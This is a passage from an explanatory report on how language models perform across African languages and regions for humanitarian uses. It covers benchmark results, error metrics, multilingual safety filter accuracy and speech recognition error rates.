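# How Unevenly Language Models Perform Across African Languages and Regions, and What This Means for Humanitarian Use

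## African languages, language models and how errors are measured

A language model is a computer program that reads and writes text using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Aid organisations in African countries have begun to consider them for jobs that used to need a trained reader or a translator, such as sorting reports of violence or putting a health warning into a local language. English dominates the writing used to build the models, so a model that does well in English may do badly in Wolof or Tigrinya. It may also do better on one country than on another, even when every text is in English. These are separate problems, and an organisation needs to know which it faces before using a model.

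### Languages, scripts and official use

People in Africa speak over 2,000 languages. Niger–Congo is the largest family by number of both languages and speakers (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, 2026). It covers most of the continent south of the Sahara and includes Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu and Wolof. Arabic, Amharic, Hausa and Somali belong to the Afroasiatic family, which is spoken in the north, the Horn and the Sahel. Luo, Dinka and Kanuri are usually classed as Nilo-Saharan, though many linguists doubt that this is a single family. Malagasy's closest relatives are in Borneo, and Afrikaans developed from Dutch. Grammar also varies widely. In Zulu, "I love you" is a single word, *ngiyakuthanda*, and fitting a whole clause into one word affects how errors are counted.

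In *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2025) count 23 scripts in active use on the continent. In the models they reviewed, they found only the three most common: Latin, Arabic and Ge'ez (the script of Amharic and Tigrinya). Test material covers slightly more scripts, as the languages that Azime and colleagues ranked include Tamasheq written in Tifinagh, the old script of the Berber-speaking peoples.

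African governments work in few of these languages. Arabic predominates as the official language across North Africa, while most governments further south work in English, French or Portuguese. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) reports that English is Nigeria's official language and that only three of the country's 512 Indigenous languages have regional recognition. Tanzania gives Swahili official status alongside English, but gives it to none of its other 117 Indigenous languages. Official status does not always lead to use. The African Union counts Swahili among its official languages but publishes its website and documents in English and French. Major newspapers and government publications follow the same pattern, so much of the written record about an African country is in a language that many of its people do not speak at home.

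People mix languages in speech and online. A message from Nairobi might read *Niko clinic lakini medicine imeisha* ("I'm at the clinic but the medicine has run out"), which uses two English nouns within Swahili grammar. Adebara and colleagues trace some of the mixing online to platforms, many of which lack spell-checkers or even text input for African languages. Mixed text is ordinary for a helpline, but researchers have given it little attention. Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 734 papers on language technology for African languages in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* and found that 5.5% dealt with mixed text.

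### How a model learns, and what makes a language lower-resource

Language models are trained to predict what comes next in a text. A component called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, over trillions of tokens for the largest models, the parameters encode a good deal of grammar and fact. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of instructions and good answers. Nobody enters the grammar of Hausa or the map of Cameroon by hand, so what a model learns about either depends on its training text, most of which comes from the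 web.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its parameters for anyone to download. An organisation can run it on its own machines, even when the internet connection fails. A commercial model runs on its company's computers, and users reach it through a paid service. Either kind can become a domain-adapted model if someone trains it further on examples of one task or subject, such as conflict reports.

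A lower-resource language has little digital text, speech or labelled data for training and testing models. Labelled data are examples that a person has marked with the right answer, such as a message tagged "urgent". Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that researchers had applied "low-resource" or a similar label to 1,073 languages, with anything from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, sorts researchers' reasons for using the term into four groups: political and economic neglect, a lack of people and devices, a lack of data and tools, and speakers' limited say in what others build for them. Amharic, for example, has tens of millions of speakers, but researchers working on it have complained of too little well-labelled data, too little computing power and too few experts.

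Massoud and Ahmadi replace the label with a score from 0 to 100. The score combines a language's presence in text collections, models, benchmarks and translated texts with the number of grammars and dictionaries that describe it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Of 8,168 languages worldwide, 73.6% score below 10. Only 210 appear in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks they checked, so for nearly all languages, a developer's claim of support cannot be checked against a common test. The score does not measure quality, so a language can rank well even if the available text is poor.

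Swahili, Hausa and Amharic rank far above most other African languages. Azime and colleagues place all three in the highest of four groups, based on available text, benchmark results, number of speakers and national AI policy. Wolof and Tigrinya are in the third group. The bottom group contains every African language missing from FLORES-200, a translation test in about 200 languages, except Nigerian Pidgin. The upper three groups together contain 58 languages, and the bottom group contains about 2,000. Hussen and colleagues found that only four African languages, Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy, were included in all the multilingual research models they compared. Even the highest-ranked African languages have fewer resources than English or French, since African languages together make up a very small part of the text online.

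### Four humanitarian uses

The first use is sorting conflict reports. A model assigns each short account of an incident to a category, such as a battle or a protest, so that analysts can count and map events without reading every account.

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), a model forecasts violence. It receives the name of a country and a 30-day period, and answers yes or no to whether deaths from armed conflict will exceed 130% of their recent level. An agency might use such answers to decide where to move staff or stocks.

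Crisis messages need to be translated in both directions, because responders need to understand what people are reporting and people need instructions they can follow. The main test material for this work is *TICO-19* (2020), created in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Universities, technology companies and the charity Translators without Borders had the same health texts translated into 35 languages, many of them African.

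Finally, organisations use models to answer people's questions by text or voice, such as where the nearest clinic is or whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy. A voice service usually uses one system to turn speech into text and a language model to compose a reply, and another system may read the reply aloud. If the first system turns "no fever" into "fever", the language model will give the wrong advice even if it makes no mistakes of its own.

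### ACLED, the source of the right answers on conflict

To test a model on conflict, researchers need events whose category or death toll is already on record. They mostly take these events from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a database of political violence and protest. ACLED began in 2010 as a small academic project on Africa and is now an independent organisation that covers the whole world and publishes more than 375,000 events a year.

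Each week, researchers who know the local context and languages go through a set list of sources, mainly news and other second-hand reports, and record who did what, where and when (ACLED, 2023). The researcher then reviews the entries, a research manager checks them against others from the region, and a final reviewer checks them against the rules used everywhere else. Each event gets a short note in English and one of six types: battles, protests, riots, explosions and remote violence, violence against civilians, or strategic developments, which covers non-violent events such as peace talks and arrests. For example, a note in ACLED's codebook records that on 16 February 2023 the armed group OLF-Shane stopped a vehicle near Abomsa, in Ethiopia's Oromia region, and abducted an unknown number of civilians.

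Some of the rules are conventions that no reader could guess. An air strike during a ground battle counts as part of the battle, and a missing death toll counts as zero. A model can therefore interpret a note correctly and still give the "wrong" label. Nemkova also warns that ACLED misses more events in countries where the media have less access. A model whose labels match ACLED's matches a careful human reading of the available reports, which is a good standard, but those reports may not match what happened.

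### The language gap and the regional gap

The language gap is the difference in a model's performance on the same task in two languages. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tests this directly by having models rate the urgency of 100 crisis scenarios translated into 29 languages. If a model rates a flood "critical" in English and "not urgent" in another language, the difference is a language gap, provided that the translation kept the meaning. A bad translation gives the model a different scenario, so the test then measures the translation system as well as the model.

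The regional gap is the difference in a model's performance on texts about two places when the texts are in the same language. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had models sort notes on 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into the same six categories. None of the notes are in an African language, so if a model sorts the Nigerian notes better than the Cameroonian ones, improving its Hausa will not close the gap.

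However, a difference between two countries' scores may not reflect a difference in the model's skill, because scores also depend on the event mix, the proportions of each type of event in the test set. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of protests and 60% of battles in both countries. It would score 88% in a country whose test set is 80% protests and 20% battles, but 67% in a country with the reverse proportions.

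Both gaps can affect the same person. Someone in northern Cameroon who reports an attack in Fulfulde relies on a model trained on little Fulfulde text and perhaps little about northern Cameroon. More Fulfulde text would help with the language, but it would help with the place only to the extent that it was about Cameroon.

### Measures of error

For example, a model might screen 100 text messages, 20 of which report an emergency. It flags 25 messages, and 15 of those are real emergencies. Accuracy is the share of all messages the model classifies correctly. Here it correctly flags 15 and correctly leaves 70 unflagged, so its accuracy is 85%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real emergencies, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real emergencies that the model flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. The people who sent the five missed messages get no help, yet those errors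 lower accuracy by only five percentage points. A model that flagged nothing would miss every emergency and still have an accuracy of 80%.

F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67. The model that flags nothing scores zero. One that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20, so its F1 is 0.33 even though its flags give the helpline no information. Nemkova includes a similar rule, which always forecasts escalation, as a baseline that a real forecaster should beat.

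With more than two categories, researchers often report macro averages. They compute precision, recall or F1 for each category and take the plain mean, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. For example, if a model correctly labels 81 of 90 protests, 2 of 5 battles and 1 of 5 riots, its accuracy is 84%. Its recall is 0.9 for protests, 0.4 for battles and 0.2 for riots, which gives a macro recall of 0.5. For an agency that cares about battles, macro recall is less misleading than accuracy.

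Some systems let a model decide a case on its own only when its confidence is above a set threshold, and pass the rest to a person. The automated share is the percentage of cases the model decides, so if it decides 700 reports out of 1,000, the share is 70%. Accuracy on those 700 is usually higher than accuracy on all 1,000, so readers need to know which figure a study reports.

A text can have several correct translations, and the usual scores measure how closely a machine's version resembles a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. For spBLEU, a program cuts both versions into word pieces and calculates the share of runs of one, two, three and four pieces in the machine's version that also occur in the human one. If the shares are 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%, the score is their geometric mean, 49, reduced if the machine's version is too short. Ticona and Anastasopoulos interpret scores below 20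 as substantial loss of information, 20 to 29 as partial meaning with major errors, and above 35 as generally understandable. They would want more than 40 for following a situation and more than 50 for messages to the public. They offer these bands as a rule of thumb, so a score of 51 does not show that a particular cholera notice is safe to send.

The other common score, chrF++, compares runs of characters as well as words and gives recall more weight than precision. An average precision of 50% and recall of 40% give a score of 42. chrF++ suits languages with long words that change form. In Swahili, *anasoma* means "she is reading" and *alisoma* means "she read". Comparing whole words finds no match between them, but chrF++ counts the shared letters. Neither score measures meaning, so a translation that drops "not" from "do not drink the river water" still matches five of the six words.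 Alabi and colleagues consider BLEU-type scores inadequate for African languages with complex word forms and point to AfriCOMET, which compares meaning more directly but covers few languages so far.

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. One error of each kind in a ten-word sentence gives a rate of 30%, and the rate can exceed 100% if the transcript has many added words. A lower rate is better, while for every other score here higher is better. The rate also depends on what counts as a word in the language. One misheard syllable gives an error rate of about 33% in "I love you" but 100% in *ngiyakuthanda*, which means the same thing in one word.

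## Benchmarks of written African languages: how large the gap is

Two models can score almost equally in English and differ widely in African languages. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, averages 81.0 in English over seven tasks and 67.0 over 14 African languages. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google with 27 billion parameters, averages 80.6 in English and 43.5 in the African languages. Azime and colleagues give both results in their report for Masakhane, a pan-African community of language researchers. An organisation choosing between the two models on English tests alone would miss this difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better, at least in the African languages that their developers test.

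### How researchers built the benchmarks

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 datasets to test models on 15 tasks in 64 African languages. The tasks include sorting news by topic, detecting hate speech, translating and summarising. Almost all the datasets already existed. In the one new task, models restore the tone marks and accents that the team removed from sentences in five languages, including Yoruba and Wolof. The full test cost about $2,500 for each of the two commercial models. A smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, keeps seven tasks and 14 languages so that researchers can test new models more cheaply.

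On the full benchmark, Ojo and colleagues found averages of 59.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 58.5 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 47.7 for Gemma 2 27B, the best open-weight model they tried. Older, specialised models often scored higher than all three. On tasks with labelled training examples, models trained for a single task averaged 70.4, compared with 58.9 for the best general model. The specialised model scored 84.6 at picking out the names of people, places and organisations, compared with 40.7 for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o was better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

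Three of AfroBench's datasets come from IrokoBench, which David Adelani and colleagues released in 2024. They had three well-known tests translated into 16 African languages. AfriXNLI contains 600 pairs of sentences per language, and the model must decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. AfriMMLU has 500 multiple-choice questions per language in five subjects, and AfriMGSM has 250 school mathematics problems. In one problem, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five fail to grow. Given this problem in Yoruba, GPT-4o answered 30, the number planted. It reached the right answer, 25, only after Ojo and colleagues added eight worked problems in Yoruba to the prompt.

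GPT-4o did far better in English than in the African languages on all three parts of IrokoBench. On sentence pairs, it scored 89.2 in English and 66.3 in the African languages. The corresponding scores were 88.0 and 63.1 on the multiple-choice questions, and 88.8 and 57.3 on mathematics.

Sahara, a benchmark by Adebara and colleagues, covers 517 languages from 50 of Africa's 54 countries. It combines 30 public datasets for 16 tasks, again including IrokoBench's three. The team tested 13 models on 600 sampled items per task. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall average, 38.9, followed by GPT-4o with 36.9. However, only 45 of the 517 languages have more than one dataset. For the other 472, the only task is to identify the language of a text. GPT-4o was the best of the 13 models at this task and was right 20.6% of the time.

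The same model can score very differently on the same benchmark in different studies. On IrokoBench's mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 17.0% in Sahara and 49.8% in AfroBench. On the multiple-choice questions, its score was higher in Sahara, at 70.0% compared with 60.4%. The two teams used different prompts and samples, and Adebara and colleagues, who ran the Sahara tests, gave the models worked examples in every task. A score therefore means little on its own, and languages or models can be compared reliably only within one team's tests.

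### African languages and those of other regions

Azime and colleagues compare languages by world region, using results from an earlier study of three models. The texts all come from FLORES-200, the translation test in about 200 languages, and have the same content in every language, so the comparison measures language gaps rather than the regional gap defined earlier. The figures below are average accuracy over three tasks: naming the language of a text, naming its topic and answering questions about a passage.

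| Languages of | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 61.4 | 69.6 | 77.5 |
| Americas and Oceania | 74.3 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| South-East Asia | 76.0 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| South Asia | 79.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Eastern Europe | 87.5 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 89.7 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| East Asia | 92.3 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Western and Central Asia | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.6 |

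Every model scores lowest on African languages. They trail the languages of western, northern and southern Europe by 28 points with Gemma 3 and by under 16 with GPT-4o. The languages of the Americas and Oceania include many with little digital text, but Gemini and GPT-4o handle them almost as well as European ones. A shortage of digital text in a region therefore does not always lead to scores as low as Africa's.

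In translation, GPT-4o's chrF++ scores for African languages are 46.2 in the easier direction and 32.0 in the harder one, compared with 66.2 and 56.9 for the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. Comparing chrF++ scores between languages requires care. GPT-4o scores only 32.8 in the harder direction for East Asian languages, although it is excellent at the other tasks in those languages. Chinese and Japanese write a word in very few characters, so a different but correct choice of word probably lowers the score more than it would in an alphabetic script.

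### How the gap changes with the task

AfroBench-Lite directly compares model performance in African languages with performance in English on each of its seven tasks. The table shows the results for the two models mentioned at the start of this section, with the gap in points.

| Task | GPT-4.1: English | African | Gap | Gemma 2 27B: English | African | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising intent | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.0 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
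| Naming the topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 | 89.3 | 66.6 | 22.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 | 93.4 | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| Knowledge questions | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 | 75.6 | 40.8 | 34.8 |
| Inference between sentences | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 | 67.8 | 43.7 | 24.1 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 | 85.6 | 30.6 | 55.0 |
| Translation into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 | 68.5 | 39.1 | 29.4 |
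| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

Recognising intent means assigning a request to one of 40 purposes, such as freezing a bank account or playing music. A few familiar words are often enough to identify the purpose, and GPT-4.1 does nearly as well in the African languages as in English. Inference and mathematics are harder because the model has to follow the whole sentence, where misreading one negation reverses the answer. However, only the better models have a small gap on intent. For Gemma 2 27B, the gap on intent is one of the widest of all.

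GPT-4.1's gap is widest in translation. To translate a message, a model must understand it and then write it correctly in another language, and models are weaker at the writing. Adebara and colleagues found the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose BLEU scores averaged about 19 for translation into English but only 9 to 11 from English or French into African languages. A responder using such a model would understand incoming messages better than the public would understand the replies.

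GPT-4.1's average gap of 14 points is probably slightly smaller than the true gap, because its English scores for reading comprehension and knowledge are strangely low. Gemma 2 9B, a much weaker model, scores 93.7 on the same English reading test, and GPT-4o scored 88.0 on the knowledge questions. Meta's Llama 4 solves 97.6% of the English mathematics problems but gets only 11.2% on the English knowledge questions, which have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The scoring program most likely marked some correct answers wrong. Without the reading and knowledge tasks, GPT-4.1's gap is 15.5 points.

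The same fault makes the gap appear to have shrunk between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The measured gap fell from 19.1 points to 14.0, mostly because English scores dropped, while the African average rose only from 66.0 to 67.0.

### How it differs between languages

Few of the 14 languages score close to the average. Azime and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash identified topics about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Wolof, Luganda and Oromo had the lowest scores. In translation, Swahili scored highest by a clear margin, while Amharic scored much lower than it had on topics. A model can do well on one task in a language and badly on another, so a good score for sorting messages in Amharic is no evidence that the model can write a notice in it.

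Azime and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o replied in the language of the prompt. It usually did in French, Portuguese and Swahili. In Fon, Sotho, Swati, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara, it often refused or answered in English. Even a correct answer in English is useless to a helpline user who cannot read it. A language-identification program judged the replies, and such programs make mistakes with closely related languages, so some replies counted as failures may have been in the right language.

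### The models of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published scores for individual languages in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the report it issued with the new model. Anthropic tested three of its own models and one each from OpenAI and Google on Global MMLU, a 42-language version of MMLU, which is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Nine of the languages are African. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The averages and gaps in the last two rows are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

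| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Swahili | 84.3 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Amharic | 85.7 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| Hausa | 78.8 | 84.1 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 88.8 |
| Malagasy | 80.9 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Somali | 78.5 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
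| Shona | 79.5 | 82.2 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| Yoruba | 73.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Chichewa | 75.9 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| Igbo | 77.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| Average of the nine | 79.4 | 82.4 | 84.5 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| Gap to English | 13.7 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-4o's gap on IrokoBench's knowledge questions was 25 points in 2024, while Gemini 3 Pro's gap on Global MMLU is about 5. Part of that difference arises because Global MMLU leaves out Wolof, Oromo and Luganda, the languages on which models did worst in AfroBench-Lite. Even so, the scores are far higher, and Gemini 3 Pro's score in Yoruba, its weakest African language on the benchmark, is only 8.2 points below its English score.

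When scores are high, a gap in points can make a large relative difference in errors look small. Gemini 3 Pro gets 5.6% of the English questions wrong and 13.8% of the Yoruba ones, about two and a half times as many. Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes more than three times as many errors in Igbo as in English.

Scores also depend on settings. Anthropic ran its newer models at their highest effort, which lets them reason at length before answering. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points lower on Global MMLU as a whole, so an organisation that turns it off to save money or time should not expect the scores in the table. The choice among one company's models can matter even more. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, an older table based on professionally translated questions, the percentages for Yoruba range from 46.1 for the weakest of five Claude models to 78.9 for the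 strongest.

Anthropic has since released stronger models but published less detail about them. It reports average Global MMLU scores of 93.2% for Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 card and 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 in its September card. Neither card has a score for any single African language.

Even so, the African scores have almost certainly risen. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 84.5% in the nine African languages in February. If Fable 5.1 had done no better in them, it would have needed to average 96.6% in the other 33 languages to reach 94.0% overall, and no model in the February table scored that high even in English. The overall average doesn't show how the gains were spread, because a single language could score 70% and lower it by less than 0.6 points. The cheaper Sonnet models have also improved more slowly. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.7% across all 42 languages, and its successor, Sonnet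 5, averaged 89.0%.

### Safety filters

Many services use a second model to catch a chatbot's harmful replies before they reach the user. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested these filters, which they call guardian models, in ten African languages. They started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

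For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules that a chatbot should follow in that setting. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and another in which it broke at least one. The team translated the rules and conversations into the African languages with Google Translate. They then had eight filters and seven general open-weight models judge whether each conversation broke the rules, and scored them by F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

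| Model | All in English | English rules, African conversation | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (filter) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (filter) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard (filter) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard (filter) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
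| Llama Guard 3 (filter) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard (filter) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Several models that were almost perfect in English lost 15 to 22 points when everything was in an African language. About half the conversations break a rule, so a filter that flagged all of them would score about 67. In the African languages, CultureGuard did no better than that, and the three filters below it in the table did worse. gpt-oss-safeguard 120B also did much worse than its smaller version, so a larger filter is not always a safer choice.

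Most of the larger models did better when the rules stayed in English. An organisation can easily write its rules in English even if its users write in Hausa. However, some smaller models did better with everything in the African language, so both approaches are worth trying.

When everything was in the African language, the misclassification rate was 24% for Swahili, 32% for Zulu, 42% for Luganda and 44% for Nyanja (also called Chichewa). The Nyanja figure is based on only 39 test items, because the team discarded the rest for poor machine translation. Each item therefore changes the rate by more than two percentage points.

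Some mistranslations must have remained after that filtering, since volunteers checked just 20 items in each of four languages, and these errors would make the filters look worse than they are. But the remaining items are ones Google Translate could handle, so they may well be easier than what real users write. None of the models had trained on African-language examples of this task, and the test included no commercial model. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting a filter based on its English score, but only a rough guide to how the best current systems would do.

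### Weaknesses of the tests

Translated questions often carry over foreign content and are sometimes awkwardly worded. Adebara and colleagues make this criticism of IrokoBench, where they found many borrowed words and foreign terms respelled to suit African pronunciation. They add that labels may not survive translation. Yoruba has few adjectives, so an English adjective can become a noun or a verb, and a test that still counts "adjective" as the correct label is then wrong. Speakers of the language might also struggle with such questions, in which case part of the measured gap comes from the test. The great advantage of translation is that the questions have the same content in every language. If questions were written separately in Hausa and English, nobody could tell whether a lower score came from the language or from harder questions.

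Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 90.5% across 44 languages on INCLUDE, a benchmark that avoids translation by taking its questions from regional academic and professional exams. The card gives no scores by language, so this average doesn't show how much translation distorts the African results.

A correct machine translation can lose points when the human reference translation in the test is wrong. Azime and colleagues blame known errors in FLORES-200 for part of Yoruba's low translation score. The errors carry over into tests that other researchers built from the same sentences, and the comparison of world regions uses only such tests. But faulty references explain only part of Yoruba's poor results, because Yoruba is also the lowest or second-lowest African language for four of the five models in Anthropic's table, whose questions do not come from FLORES-200.

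Benchmarks are public, so a model's training text may also have included the test questions and answers, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. Ojo and colleagues could not check for this because developers disclose too little about their training data. Such overlap could widen or narrow the measured gap. English MMLU questions have been online for years in many copies, which would raise English scores most. If the training text included the African versions, scores in those languages would overstate the model's ability.

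Published scores can also overstate a model's performance when they come from the best of several prompts. Ojo and colleagues tried up to five prompts per task and reported the best result, to be fair to models that are sensitive to wording. GPT-4o was very sensitive to wording in the mathematics and hate speech tasks. An organisation that writes a single prompt can expect somewhat lower scores.

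A model's average gap can be much smaller than its gap in the language a user needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an average gap of 4.4 points across the languages in Global MMLU, but its gap in Igbo is 16.2 points, the only relevant figure for an agency working in south-eastern Nigeria. The average is lower because most of the languages are European or Asian, and the model's gaps in those tend to be smaller.

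### Is the gap closing?

There is good evidence that the gap is narrowing. Gemma 2 27B and its successor, Gemma 3 27B, are the same size and score about the same in English on AfroBench-Lite (80.6 and 79.5), but the average for African languages rose from 43.5 to 52.6. Here the gap narrowed because the African scores improved, unlike in the change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 7 points in Yoruba and 5 in Hausa over the previous version, while its English score barely changed.

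Models have not improved at every task or in every language. Gemma 3's score for translation into African languages fell from 39.1 to 33.1, while its scores for understanding them improved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly worse than its predecessor in Igbo. The best recent results come from multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer with a single letter, so they are weak evidence that it can write clear advice in Somali.

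The main objection is that the gap closes first for languages that already have data. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, accepts that even modest amounts of good data can help a language, but writes in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* (2026) that progress has been uneven and has depended largely on which languages developers prioritise. Scores tend to rise with the amount of text available, and Swahili and Amharic are closest to English in most of Anthropic's results. But the largest recent gains were in Yoruba and Hausa, which had more room to improve, so among languages with a reasonable supply of text, the lower-scoring ones can catch up.

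The objection is much stronger for languages outside that group. Global MMLU has no questions in Tigrinya, Kanuri, Fulfulde, Dinka or Nuer, which aid organisations encounter in Ethiopia, around Lake Chad or in South Sudan. FLORES-200 includes these five languages but omits roughly 2,000 other African languages. Even among AfroBench's 64 languages, 60% appear in fewer than five of its datasets. Chair's organisation is supporting new benchmarks for up to 100 African languages. The gap has not been measured for most of the rest, so no one can yet tell whether it is closing.

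## Tests of speech and of knowledge about African places

The tests in the previous section use written text, but many people who contact an aid organisation will speak instead of typing. They will also ask about local matters, such as a clinic, a food or a custom, which most of those tests leave out. When a system answers a spoken question wrongly, it may have transcribed the words incorrectly, misinterpreted their meaning or lacked the relevant fact. Better speech recognition cannot supply a missing fact, so an organisation needs to know which failure causes the system's errors.

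### Transcribing African languages

*AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen speech systems on 20 languages spoken in Africa and on English in 108 African accents. Some, such as OpenAI's Whisper, handle only speech, while others, such as Gemini and GPT-4o, are language models that accept audio as well as text. The table shows word error rates in percent for eight of the languages. A dash marks a missing result.

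| Language | Whisper large-v3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Omnilingual ASR 7B | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62.8 | 74.0 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 11.5 |
| Yoruba | 93.8 | 101.1 | 27.4 | 32.0 | 17.7 |
| Zulu | – | 135.8 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| Hausa | 95.1 | 118.6 | 31.4 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | – | 135.8 | 40.4 | 26.6 | 10.5 |
| Igbo | – | 112.2 | 50.0 | 57.4 | 23.2 |
| Amharic | 165.8 | 245.4 | 57.5 | 23.6 | 27.5 |
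| Fulani (Fulfulde) | – | 157.0 | 61.6 | 53.4 | – |

On English audiobooks, Whisper's error rate is 3.5% and GPT-4o's is 9.6%. Sahara-v2 has the lowest error rate in six of the eight languages, but its developer, Intron, employs several of the benchmark's authors and made some of the recordings, so an organisation should confirm that result on its own audio.

For the benchmark's medical recordings, native speakers translated existing written conversations between doctors and patients and read them aloud, producing about 37 hours of audio in 19 languages, with no recordings of real patients. On this audio, Gemini 3 Flash's error rate was 15.8% in Swahili, 29.7% in Hausa and 49.6% in Igbo. A frightened caller who hesitates or calls from a noisy street would probably be harder to transcribe.

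The rates for Yoruba also leave out errors in accents and tone marks, which the team removed before scoring. These marks can distinguish one Yoruba word from another, so confusing *ọkọ* (husband) with *oko* (farm) does not count as an error.

A responder may need speech translated rather than transcribed. Awobade and colleagues also tested systems on translating African speech into English text, and there the language models did better than Whisper. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 32.6 BLEU on Swahili, compared with 5.5 for Whisper large-v3. On Igbo, however, Gemini scored only 5.8.

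A voice service must also recognise which language a caller is speaking. SimbaBench, the benchmark in *Voice of a Continent* (2025), uses public collections of African speech to test this, along with transcription and reading text aloud.

### Error rates above 100%

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A blank transcript has a rate of exactly 100% because every word is missing. Only added words can raise the rate above that, and there is no limit on how many a transcript can contain.

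Suppose a caller says *Mtoto wangu ana homa*, which is Swahili for "My child has a fever". If the system transcribes all four words correctly but then repeats *homa* six times, the six added words divided by the four spoken words give a word error rate of 150%. If it writes the correct English translation instead, four of the five English words count as wrong and the fifth as added, so the rate is 125%, even though a responder who reads English could act on the message.

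Awobade and colleagues found that Whisper sometimes repeated text or filled silences with unrelated words, while the language models often paraphrased and sometimes answered a question that nobody had asked. A few transcripts with many added words can therefore push the average error rate over 100%, even if many of the others are usable. GPT-4o's average error rate exceeded 100% in 14 of the 20 languages.

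Faulty test data can have the same effect. On a set of Hausa Bible recordings, six of seven systems had error rates between 102% and 112%, though several of the six did far better on other Hausa speech. The most likely explanation is that the recordings do not match the reference transcripts.

### African-accented English

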